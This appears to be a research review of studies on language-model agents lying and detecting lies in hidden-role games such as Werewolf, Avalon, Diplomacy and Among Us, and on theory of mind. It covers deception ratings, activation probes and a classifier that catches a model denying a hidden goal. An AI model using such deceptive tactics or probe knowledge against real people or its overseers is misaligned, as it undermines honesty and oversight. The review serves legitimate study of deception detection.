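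Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places in the Werewolf evaluation of 22 January 2026. Kelly says they could spot contradictions between a player's public claims and votes, and use these to build agreement with teammates. But the same two models also led Game Arena's chess ranking, and chess involves no lying, so part of their lead at Werewolf may reflect general reasoning ability. Google DeepMind, which makes both models, also helps run Game Arena. The evaluation predates Opus 4.6, so it includes none of the models in the Clocktower games described above.

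### How often models fall for it

A model can rank highly and still be fairly easy to fool, because rankings only compare models with each other. One absolute test is whether players on the majority side vote for hidden opponents more often than they would by chance. The SocialGym study (He et al.) made this comparison using 2,082 votes from 270 games of Werewolf. A villager's vote counted as correct if it named a living werewolf, and chance was the probability that a random vote for another living player would be correct.

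The researchers conclude that a model has no reliable advantage over chance if the 95% confidence interval around its hit rate includes the chance rate. If chance is 40%, a model that casts 100 votes must vote for a werewolf at least 50 times to show a reliable advantage. With only a few dozen votes per model, a tournament would therefore detect only large advantages.

Models can also notice that a player is acting suspiciously but misjudge why. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who belongs to neither team and wins if the others vote him out, so suspicious behaviour may come from a werewolf trying to hide or a Jester trying to attract votes. Over 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 60% to 70% of the time, while the werewolves never won more than 20%. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of their games.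 This mistake is surprising because werewolves know who their partners are, so they can tell that any other player acting suspiciously isn't a werewolf. All three models were well behind the best ones when Mittal published the study in June 2026, so newer models may do better.

### When players remember earlier games

Ellawela ran 188 games of Avalon between copies of GPT-5.1. In most of them, the agents could remember earlier games, so an agent that lied could get a reputation for it. In the longest series, the same five agents played 50 games in a row. After each game, the software revealed all roles, and the agents then wrote notes about one another.

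In these notes, the agents described the same player differently depending on the player's role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he had been good and never after games in which he had been evil. For Alice, the counts were 28 and 1. The agents wrote the notes after learning Bob's role, so the counts don't show that they could tell good Bob from evil Bob while playing.

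The reputations seem to have affected later games. After 20 games, Alice and Diana had collected the most positive descriptions, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana were on approved mission teams 150 times, 46% more than Bob and Eve, who were on them 103 times. The gap was still 38% when Ellawela left out the times that leaders chose themselves.

That is a questionable way to choose a team, because the game dealt the roles at random each time, so Alice was no more likely to be good in game 21 than Eve was. Knowing how Alice behaves when she is evil could help the others catch her, but trusting her in general only makes it easier for an evil Alice to join a mission and sabotage it. Some agents noticed the problem, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil.

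Memory may still have helped the good side overall. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, ten for each number of players from five to ten. Across all group sizes, evil won 48 games without memory and 40 with it. The difference of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16, so it could be chance.

Deception was more clearly associated with how much a model reasoned before each decision. Evil players passed early missions to build trust in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort. They did so in none of six low-effort games from the same experiment, and in only 27 of 76 other five-player games with low effort. Longer reasoning probably helps a model put off an immediate gain for a later one. But twelve games is a small sample, and the tactic was no more common at high effort (four of six games) than at medium effort (five of six). The prompts also told evil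 players to deceive and appear trustworthy.

### Comparisons with people

A specialised agent has beaten human players at Avalon, but evidence on how general-purpose models compare with people is thin and mostly out of date. The most direct comparison, *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Ten copies of the model played 35 games of Mafia, with two mafia members and eight bystanders in each game. Each agent decided when to send a message, as people do in a group chat, whereas in most earlier set-ups, such as *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), players took turns or bid for the right to speak.

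For the human games, Kao and colleagues used 28 transcripts that other researchers had collected from paid online workers. They gave both sets of transcripts, without the roles, to GPT-4-Turbo and asked it to name the two mafia members. A lower success rate meant better deception. The table shows this rate, averaged over transcripts that ended after different numbers of days.

| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
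|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The data are too weak to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people. The gap of about 6 points in the first row has a margin of error of about 14, even if all the transcripts are treated as independent. They aren't, because the same game appears several times, once for each day. Part of the gap also comes from the human games having slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. And the result reverses on the fourth day, although the paper describes it as consistent across days. On that day the detector caught at least one mafia member in 78% of the GPT-4o games and 62.5% of the human ones, though there were only nine GPT-4o games and eight human ones.

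The transcripts are also hard to compare. A typical GPT-4o game contained about 29,500 words, almost 70 times as many as a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that the length didn't overwhelm the detector, because it became more accurate as it saw more days. But later transcripts also contain more votes and deaths, which could have improved its guesses more than the extra text worsened them. The workers, whose messages averaged six words, may not have been trying very hard. Above all, the study measures who can fool GPT-4-Turbo, and people might notice things in a GPT-4o transcript that it missed.

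Typing also removes cues that people normally use to lie and to catch liars. *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a Werewolf agent that analyses video of human players, including their gestures and facial expressions, and answers through a talking avatar. Against plain GPT-4o agents, it won 82% of 50 games as the werewolves and 38% of 50 as the village, compared with 72% and 28% when the plain agents played each other. Each difference amounts to five games, and the opponents were again old models.

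In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one person joined seven newer language models in eight-player Werewolf. With a human werewolf, the werewolves won 8 of 10 games, compared with 9 of 20 in the corresponding games without people. With a human on the village's side, the village won 7 of 10, compared with 18 of 20. Taken at face value, these results mean that people were better at deceiving than the models they replaced but worse at detecting deception. However, each condition with a person had only ten games, so the true win rate of the teams with a human werewolf could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

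In the same study, He, Huang and colleagues used a questionnaire to place models on a scale from persuasive to compliant, with compliant models tending to accommodate others instead of pushing their own view. They report that compliant models did better as werewolves, probably because they attracted less attention, and warn that such models could be harder to catch if they had harmful goals. Werewolves won 45% of games in their two best line-ups and 10% in their two worst.

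The paper's own results complicate this idea, plausible as it is. The werewolves' identities can be inferred from its table of how often each company's models identified other players' roles. Models from Zhipu and ByteDance, the two companies at the compliant end of the paper's scale, appear to have been the werewolves in two line-ups. They won 45% of games in one and only 20% in the other, so the other players' models mattered a great deal. OpenAI models appear to have been the werewolves in both line-ups with a 10% win rate. The OpenAI models on the scale include GPT 3.5 and GPT 4.1, which are both old, so the OpenAI werewolves may have lost because they played badly, whatever their style of persuasion.

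## How can an agent work out who is lying?

A player in a hidden-role game can rarely prove that a single statement is false. But she can estimate how likely another player's claims, votes and mission results would be under each role he might have, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that he has each role.

Suppose a villager in Werewolf faces four other living players, two of them werewolves. Without further information, each is a werewolf with probability 1/2. One of them, Gregor, had accused a player who has since died and turned out to be innocent. If werewolves make such accusations 60% of the time and villagers 30% of the time, the probability that Gregor is a werewolf becomes

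0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 2/3

The other three players now look slightly less suspicious. There are still exactly two werewolves, so these three players' probabilities of being a werewolf must add up to 4/3, and each falls from 1/2 to 4/9.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, and here it is 2. If Gregor also did something else that is twice as common among werewolves, his probability would rise to 4/5. But this calculation is correct only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first, given his role. People usually vote for the player they have accused, so Gregor's vote against the same innocent player would add very little evidence.

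The villager isn't told the 60% and 30% rates, and they are difficult to estimate because werewolves change their behavior when they expect others to reason this way. If werewolves accuse innocent players only 30% of the time, the accusation is not evidence either way. If they go down to 10% while villagers stay at 30%, it becomes evidence of innocence, and Gregor's probability falls to 1/4. Reasoning well can therefore help the village even when it can't identify anyone, because it leads werewolves to make fewer accusations, which are one of their main ways to get innocent players executed.

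Some evidence doesn't depend on such rates. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) gives an example from Avalon with five players, two of them evil. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one of the two evil players, so Eve, the fifth player, is good, whatever anyone says about her. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, failed to work this out.

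### Separating the probabilities from the talk

Because of such failures, Rahimirad and colleagues took the calculation away from the language model. Their agent, GRAIL, plays Avalon with four good and two evil players. It always plays on the good side, and the game has no Merlin. On each turn, it works as follows:

1. A small neural network estimates how likely each player is to be evil, given the teams, votes and mission results so far. It learned this from more than 100,000 past games without their dialogue, which is how GRAIL gets the rates that the villager lacked.
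2. A language model reads the discussion and decides whether the suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. The program turns this into a prior probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. The number β starts near zero and grows during the game.
3. A factor graph, a network that links the unknown roles to the evidence and the rules, combines these estimates with the fact that exactly two players are evil. It searches for the most probable assignment of roles and gives each player a suspicion score.
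4. A fixed rule proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil. The language model uses the scores to write what GRAIL says.

The language model never has to state a probability, a task that models often do badly. The design also limits how much a persuasive player can reduce suspicion of himself. With β = 0.1, even a favourable verdict on everything he has said reduces the odds that he is evil by only a third.

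Rahimirad and colleagues tested how much each part of GRAIL contributed by removing the parts one at a time, using language models of three sizes. Without the language model's assessment of the discussion, GRAIL still won 75% of its games with the smallest model. With that assessment alone, its results fell sharply as the model got smaller. The full version beat both, so the discussion helped, but votes and mission results supplied most of the information. A plain language-model agent did worse with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion, because the larger model tended to comply when evil players asked to join the team.

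GRAIL won 60 of 80 games against other AI agents, and an agent using the full DeepSeek-R1 won 57. The difference is too small to mean much, but GRAIL wrote less than a tenth as much text.

GRAIL then played against people. In each of 15 trials, three people played two games. Two played on the evil side, and the third joined three AI agents on the good side. The agents were GRAIL in one game and OpenAI's o4-mini in the other, in random order, and the participants didn't know any AI was playing. The good side won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with o4-mini.

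Rahimirad and colleagues call GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. But with only 15 games, its true win rate could be from about 42% to 85%, and the difference from o4-mini narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). The study also had no all-human good team for comparison. The votes are better evidence, because GRAIL judged proposed teams more accurately than its human teammates did (*p* = 0.007). However, the human players were novices, so the result doesn't show how GRAIL would do against experienced liars.

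People were harder to read than other agents. GRAIL remained less certain of people's roles late in the game, and the language model's verdicts mattered more. GRAIL also doesn't model what the other players believe about it, which an agent would need to do to play Merlin.

### Training a detector to recognise tactics

GRAIL reduces everything a player says to "higher", "lower" or "the same". *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to analyse how each player may be misleading the others. The training data come from 250 artificial games of Avalon with three good players, two evil players and no special roles. One good player, the Investigator, tries to identify the evil ones.

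A program fixed the roles and mission results of most of these games in advance, and language models wrote dialogue to fit. Each speaker had to use one of 37 tactics. The researchers took these tactics from theories of communication and sorted them by how a statement relates to the truth (open, selective, careless or false) and by its social goal (cooperating, defending oneself, exploiting the situation or harming others). "Truthful misdirection", for example, means giving accurate details that distract from what matters.

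After each round, the Investigator writes down its reasoning. For each of the other players, it explains the events once assuming the player is good and once assuming the player is evil. It then rates its suspicion on a five-step scale and describes what the player believes. For strong suspects, it adds what they want others to believe. It ends with a statement to the group and a list of suspects.

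GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of this reasoning without seeing the roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better one. In the chosen versions, GPT-5.4 named both evil players at the end of 93.2% of games, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The 93.2% figure overstates how well GPT-5.4 detects liars, because Claude knew the roles and, when both versions met its other criteria, preferred the one closer to the truth.

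Saad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on this reasoning and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table compares the model before training with two of their detectors, one that writes only the reasoning and one that also names each speaker's tactic. "Both named" is the share of games in which the final list contained exactly the two evil players. F1 combines the share of listed players who are evil with the share of evil players who are listed. The last row is a calculated baseline for a detector that suspects everyone.

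| | Both named, artificial games | Both named, human games | F1 per round, human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning only | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trained, reasoning only | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Untrained, with tactics | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Trained, with tactics | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Suspecting everyone | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |

On 25 artificial games kept out of training, the detector that names tactics identified both evil players 18 times. Claude Opus 5.5 also managed 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14. That is impressive for a model with eight billion parameters, but it was trained on 225 games from the same source and the larger models weren't. The artificial games may also contain clues that real ones lack, since human liars aren't limited to "evil" lines. About 86% of the tactics assigned to speakers were available only to good players or only to evil ones, so recognising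 how a language model writes an "evil" line was often enough to identify the role.

The 20 human games are therefore a more important test, and the results are much weaker. The detector that names tactics identified both evil players in 7 games, compared with 4 before training. The other detector did no better on average than before training. Saad and colleagues emphasise that all their trained detectors beat the untrained model on F1 per round, but these scores range from 0.53 to 0.60, and suspecting all five other players in every round would score 0.57. They attribute the gain mainly to the detectors catching more of the evil players, and note that the reward gave partial credit to lists with extra names. Training may have made the detectors more suspicious without making them much better at telling liars from honest players.

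The paper's subtitle also includes a claim to help with *resisting* deception. Its tests measure only whether a detector identifies the right players in completed games, so they don't show whether the detector would keep to a correct answer when someone tries to persuade it otherwise.

### Lies in Diplomacy

Avalon players know that exactly two of them are evil. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over Europe, nobody has a secret role, and anyone may lie about where their armies will go. Players negotiate privately, and then all moves take effect at once. Most messages are honest, since a player who always lied would have no allies.

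Peskov and colleagues published a dataset of these conversations in 2020, in which senders marked whether their messages were lies and recipients marked whether they thought so. According to *PU-Lie* (2025), it contains 17,289 messages from 12 games, and only about 4.5% are deceptive. A detector that labeled every message honest would be right about 95% of the time but catch no lies. Some messages have no label. *PU-Lie* treats these as a mixture of lies and honest messages, because counting them all as honest would train a detector to overlook any lies among them.

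Many of the lies in the dataset have little to do with strategy. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) focuses on messages that deceive another player about moves, which make up less than 1.7% of the dataset. It translates negotiations into a formal description of the proposed moves, so that a program can, in principle, work out what each side would gain if the other kept its word. A generous offer is suspicious if the proposer would profit from breaking it. This method uses the position on the board as well as the wording of the messages. The test set contained 80 lies in 1,000 messages, a higher share than in the full dataset, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms per lie in ordinary play.

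People are poor at this task too. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), players from Diplomacy forums played against each other and against Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent. They received 2,276 messages from other people, 45 of which were lies. They suspected 162 of these messages, but only five of those were lies. Picking 162 at random would have caught about three.

Recipients marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet people broke more commitments than Cicero did. A detector trained on what recipients believed to be lies would learn these misjudgements, so the senders' own labels are essential.

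### Ratings and activations in Among Us

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ask whether, as models get stronger, their ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. Their text version of the game has five crewmates and two impostors, and the prompts explain the rules without suggesting any lies. The researchers ran 2,054 games, randomly assigning the seats to 18 models from April 2025 or earlier.

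Each model has two Elo ratings, one for deception and one for detection. The deception rating is updated after each game the model plays as an impostor, using the usual Elo formula with the crewmates' average rating as the opponent's rating. The detection rating works the same way for crewmates.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step, had much higher deception ratings than other models but similar detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI favours deception over detection. In a separate set of 400 games between two models, the larger model, Llama 3.3, was the better impostor, and the smaller, Phi-4, was the better crewmate.

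This evidence is weaker than it seems because both ratings depend only on wins, and impostors can win by killing efficiently and crewmates by finishing their tasks. The same difference in skill also tends to produce a smaller gap in detection ratings than in deception ratings, because a crewmate shares the result with four teammates and an impostor with only one.

An agent can still become a better impostor by lying better. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023), an earlier study of a similar game, in which stronger models deceived better mainly because they were more persuasive in discussions. It also summarises research on Among Us, including *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and reports that language models in the game mostly equivocate rather than lie outright.

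The second part of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's study looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, on the activations from the middle of Phi-4. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where *h* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* is high for dishonest text and low for honest text. The training examples didn't come from the game. They contrasted a model pretending to be honest with one pretending to be dishonest.

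The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier reached 0.98 on what players said in Among Us, without access to their private reasoning. On all actions, most of which involve no speech, it reached 0.65 from the action alone and 0.95 with the reasoning included.

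The classifier is probably worse at detecting deception than these numbers suggest. In these games, deception nearly coincides with being an impostor, and the prompt tells every impostor its role. A classifier could score well by detecting traces of that role in the activations, which may be present even when the impostor is telling the truth. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility, and they also found that the classifier reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". A stricter test would compare an impostor's lies with the same impostor's honest statements.

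The classifiers also failed to identify wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers suggest this is because a model reading someone else's wrong answer isn't trying to deceive anyone. When they gave Phi-4 the beginning of such answers, it tended to finish them truthfully. If the researchers are right, the classifiers respond to something like pretending and won't catch honest mistakes.

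Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can describe. A feature associated with promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.97. But strengthening such features in Llama 3.3 didn't provide a way to stop deception, because small changes had no visible effect and larger ones made the model produce nonsense.

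All these methods require access to the liar's activations. A developer can monitor its own model this way, but another player in the game can't, and neither can someone negotiating with a company's AI agent.

### Detecting manipulation outside games

None of these studies shows that practice at hidden-role games makes an agent better at recognising a scam or a manipulative salesperson. GRAIL would need major changes before it could be used for either task, because it relies on records of past Avalon games and on knowing how many players are evil. Saad and colleagues say they haven't tested their detectors outside Avalon.

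Liars are much rarer outside these games, so an agent that learned from them how suspicious to be would accuse far too many honest people. The accusation that raised the probability that Gregor was a werewolf from 1/2 to 2/3 was twice as common among werewolves as among villagers. If one email sender in 1,000 is a fraud, equally strong evidence against a sender would raise the probability of fraud to only about 1 in 500. The agent would also lack the votes and mission results there that GRAIL mostly relied on.

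Classifiers that use activations are more promising. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including the Among Us software, and then tested the classifiers on two models. Both models denied having a certain hidden goal, but one of them was lying. Nothing in the text showed which model was lying, but the best classifier separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

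So a classifier trained to detect lies in one setting can detect them in another, but it is unclear how much the games contributed to this. Each source supplied at most 8,000 conversations, so Among Us made up at most 5% of the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set out to detect only statements that the model believes to be false. Even a classifier that did this perfectly would miss true statements chosen to mislead.

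## Do the agents model what other players believe?

An agent playing a werewolf changes what the other players believe when it persuades them to execute an innocent player. It may have worked out their beliefs and planned around them, or it may have repeated a kind of accusation that usually works. To tell the difference, researchers have to distinguish whether an agent can answer questions about other players' beliefs from whether it uses those beliefs when it decides what to do.

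In people the two abilities usually go together, but in language models they can come apart. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had open models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured each model's average regret, the points it lost per round compared with the best possible play:

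regret = (1/*T*) Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r*ₜ is the model's score in round *t*, and *r*\*ₜ is the score of the best reply. Against an opponent that always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper has a regret of 0, and one who moves at random has a regret of 1. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.05, but its actual regret was 0.97, almost the same as random play. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind.

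### The false-belief test

Most evidence on literal theory of mind comes from written versions of the false-belief test, in which the model predicts where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children on forty tasks. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write these tasks from scratch so that no model could have memorised them.

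*ToMBench* (2024) describes how researchers disagreed about early results of this kind. Some suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models by itself. Others compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The classic stories are so widely known that a model may have learned their pattern, and small changes to a story can make it fail. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn with a "chocolate" label. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she couldn't see the popcorn.

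Keller and Eisenmann also report that Pi and colleagues, replying to Ullman, found that many of these errors disappeared once the story explained what a transparent bag lets people see. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it knows too little about transparent bags, even if it can reason about beliefs. A right answer can be just as misleading. *SimpleToM* (2024) points out that if a story says a character "notices" something, a model can answer from that word alone.

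In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) controlled for several such cues. In half of their 192 passages the character sees the object move, so always choosing the old location scores only 50%. They also varied which location the passage mentioned first and last. Of 41 open models, 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The models averaged 56.4% and the best scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models did better, which suggests that learning to predict text can produce some sensitivity to beliefs. But no model's predictions fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. Both people and models attributed false beliefs more readily when a passage said "John thinks" than when it said "John looks in".

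Trott and colleagues' main results come from fairly small models, and the basic test is now too easy for leading ones. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, what a mistaken character believed was in a container. They answered correctly 99.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that simple changes to the format can still cause errors.

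### Acting on a belief

SimpleToM tests whether a model can tell what a character knows and predict what the character will do. For example, a shopper takes a closed can of mouldy crisps to the till, and the model has to say whether she knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the can or complain about it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used both kinds of question to test three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time.

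Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so a score far below that suggests the model often predicted what the shopper would do if she knew about the mould. A reminder of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, so the model had some of the knowledge it needed but had failed to apply it. Saxena and colleagues don't rule out that it also lacked some of the reasoning ability it needed.

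Ackerman tested whether 28 models, many of them much larger, act on what other players believe in an unfamiliar game. The player and a teammate, B, watch objects go into containers while people enter and leave the room. Suppose B puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and someone then replaces the apple with a ball. The player learns that B will be asked what is in the bag. Before B answers, the player can tell B something, ask someone a question or pass. A correct answer earns the team 1 point, but telling or asking loses half a point. The player should tell B about the ball, but pass if B already knows. If the question goes to an opponent, the player should pass or lie.

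When models had to answer without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer models matched the ten human participants at judging what others knew, but none could reliably tell when their own information might be out of date. When allowed to reason in writing first, the best models were nearly perfect at both.

In a follow-up, some of the more capable models, again without reasoning, chose correctly only 64% of the time when they had to distinguish a teammate with a true belief from one with a false belief. Their score rose to 97% when a list stated what each player knew or believed, so they understood the rules and payoffs but had trouble working out what each player knew or believed. In many of their errors, they told a teammate something the teammate already knew.

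Reasoning also made models better at deceiving. They were more likely to give up half a point to lie when the opponent knew the truth, and to keep it when the opponent already held a false belief. However, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that character training may be the reason, so a model that doesn't lie may still understand what its opponent believes.

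### Simpler explanations for good play

An agent can choose the right action without representing anyone's beliefs. It may have memorised a tactic. Human players, for example, have long sacrificed teammates to gain trust, which they call "bussing". The model playing the minion in Blood on the Clocktower may have been using a tactic learned from them when it invited its own Demon to accuse it, although it seemed to be planning around what the good players would conclude. An agent may also react to a surface cue, such as hesitation, or exploit a pattern in its opponents' behaviour.

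One advantage of Ackerman's game is that its new rules make memorised tactics less useful. Ackerman also made the scenarios harder by adding either irrelevant events or changes in what someone knew or believed. Among models that answered without reasoning, the irrelevant events had little consistent effect, but the changes in knowledge or belief made the successful models less accurate. This suggests they were tracking beliefs, but some of the added changes involved moving objects back and forth, which may also have made it harder to remember where the objects were.

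### A player who wants to look guilty

Agents can do well in ordinary Werewolf by relying on surface cues, because voting for the most suspicious player is a good strategy even without considering why they look suspicious. Mittal added a Jester, who wins if the others vote him out, so this strategy no longer works.

Mittal's game has two werewolves and one Jester. If all three look equally guilty and nobody else does, the villagers' main suspect has a 1/3 chance of being the Jester, and executing him loses them the game. The villagers therefore need to work out what the suspect wants the others to believe. The Jester has to reason about what both groups believe, because he must convince the villagers that he is a werewolf without letting the werewolves, who know he isn't one, realise that he is the Jester.

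To check that the Jester caused the difficulty, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager in 11 games with GPT-4.1. The village won all 11, compared with 35% of otherwise similar games with the Jester. GPT-4.1 could therefore play the two-team game very well without showing that it understood anyone's motives. The failure occurred even though the prompts warned players that a suspicious player might be the Jester. It also persisted when Mittal shuffled the roles between games, so the werewolves weren't just reacting to a particular name.

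The Jester won 55% of games overall in the study's detailed results, below the 60% to 70% given in its abstract. His win rate ranged from 30% to 70%, depending on the model and whether he had notes from earlier games. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most with notes, winning seven of ten games instead of three, though the difference could be due to chance. Its notes included advice to look like a werewolf without looking like a villager pretending to be one, which requires thinking about how others will interpret an action.

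Another result makes the villagers' failure harder to interpret. Mittal gave the public transcripts to DeepSeek-V3.1 and asked it to name everyone's role. It identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four roles. Mittal concludes that the transcripts contain nothing that separates a Jester from a werewolf, but one model's failure can't establish that. If it were true, even a perfect reasoner couldn't have told the villagers which suspect to spare, although it could have advised them to vote more cautiously. It still wouldn't explain the werewolves' failure, because they know who their partners are.

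### Poker players who take notes

An agent can play well just by learning regularities in an opponent's behaviour. In Riemer and colleagues' experiment, a simple program that learned from counts of past moves had a regret of 0.08, far below that of any language model. An agent that remembers its opponents might be doing something similar.

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, claim more than this for their poker agents. In each session, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em. The researchers varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy. They ran each of the four combinations five times, for 20 sessions in total. A language model then rated the notes on a scale from 0 to 5:

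- Level 0: nothing about a particular opponent;
- Level 1: a frequency, such as how often he folds;
- Level 2: a trait, such as "aggressive player";
- Level 3: a conditional prediction, such as what he probably holds if he stops betting;
- Level 4: a plan based on the opponent's habits;
- Level 5: a claim about what the opponent thinks of the agent, for instance that he considers it cautious and will therefore believe its bluffs.

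Agents with notes and strategy advice reached an average highest level of 3.0, and those with notes alone reached 2.8. Agents without notes scored 0 in all ten of their sessions. GPT-4o independently rated 127 samples, and its ratings matched the original ratings exactly for about 80% of them.

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour to emerge, but their method largely guaranteed that result. The ratings came from the memory files, and the instructions forbade agents without memory to create files, so those agents would have scored 0 however carefully they thought about their opponents. Lin and Hou also say that nobody prompted the agents to model others, but the prompt without strategy advice told them to track their opponents.

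The experiment doesn't show that the notes improved play either. Either all three agents at a table had notes or none did, so agents with notes never played against agents without them. Among agents with strategy advice, the average gap between the richest and poorest player was 45,246 chips with notes and 22,535 without. This difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), and a larger gap doesn't mean better play. The 45,246 figure also exceeds the 30,000 chips that the three players started with between them, so either players could buy more or there is an error.

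The notes were also not very accurate. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55% matched the direction in which the opponent's play differed from the other players', which is close to chance. More emphatic descriptions tended to be about players who differed more (*r* = 0.36). After writing a description, agents changed their play about twice as much as agents without notes did at arbitrary points, but a test of this change found no significant effect (*p* = 0.26). All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

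Even an accurate Level 3 note describes an opponent's behaviour rather than his beliefs. An agent can use the note "He folds when I raise" without considering why he folds. Researchers could check whether an agent relies on its notes by swapping those on two opponents. To test whether it models beliefs, they could show its last bluff to one opponent and hide it from another with the same record. An agent that tracks beliefs should then bluff the two differently.

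### Hints that an eavesdropper can hear

Cooperating partners may understand each other simply because they think alike. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game that can detect this. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve doesn't know. Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three digits and gives a public hint for each digit's keyword. Bob and Eve both guess the code, and the game then reveals it. Eve wins if she guesses correctly twice or Bob guesses wrongly twice. Otherwise, Alice and Bob win after eight turns.

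Suppose keyword 3 is "thunder", keyword 4 is "plane", and Alice has already used "lightning" and "Zeus" as hints for keyword 3. Another hint about storms would help Eve, so Alice says "Oklahoma City", whose basketball team is called the Thunder. Bob might think she means "plane", since people fly there. But he can reason that Alice expects Eve to connect storms with keyword 3, so Alice would choose an odd hint for "thunder". This is second-order theory of mind, because Bob is thinking about what Alice believes Eve believes.

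Lupu and colleagues used the game to test whether models can take Eve's perspective. After each model playing Alice gave its hints, they asked it to predict Eve's guess. Nearly all the models predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly on almost every turn, though she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and a 4% chance of picking the right code out of 24. Only Llama 3.1-70B recognised that Eve had to guess at random at the start. Stressing in the prompt that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. If the models playing Alice had really expected Eve to succeed, they should also have given different hints.

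They also adapted a test in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box and has to say what another child would expect to find there. After revealing the keywords, they asked the model playing Eve what a second eavesdropper would have guessed beforehand. Most models did well when any answer other than the real keywords counted as correct, but none scored above 10% when the answer had to match the model's own earlier wrong guess. Neither version shows much about whether models track what others believe. A model can pass the easier one by avoiding the words it has just seen, and it may fail the harder one because it can't see its earlier guess and guesses differently the second time.

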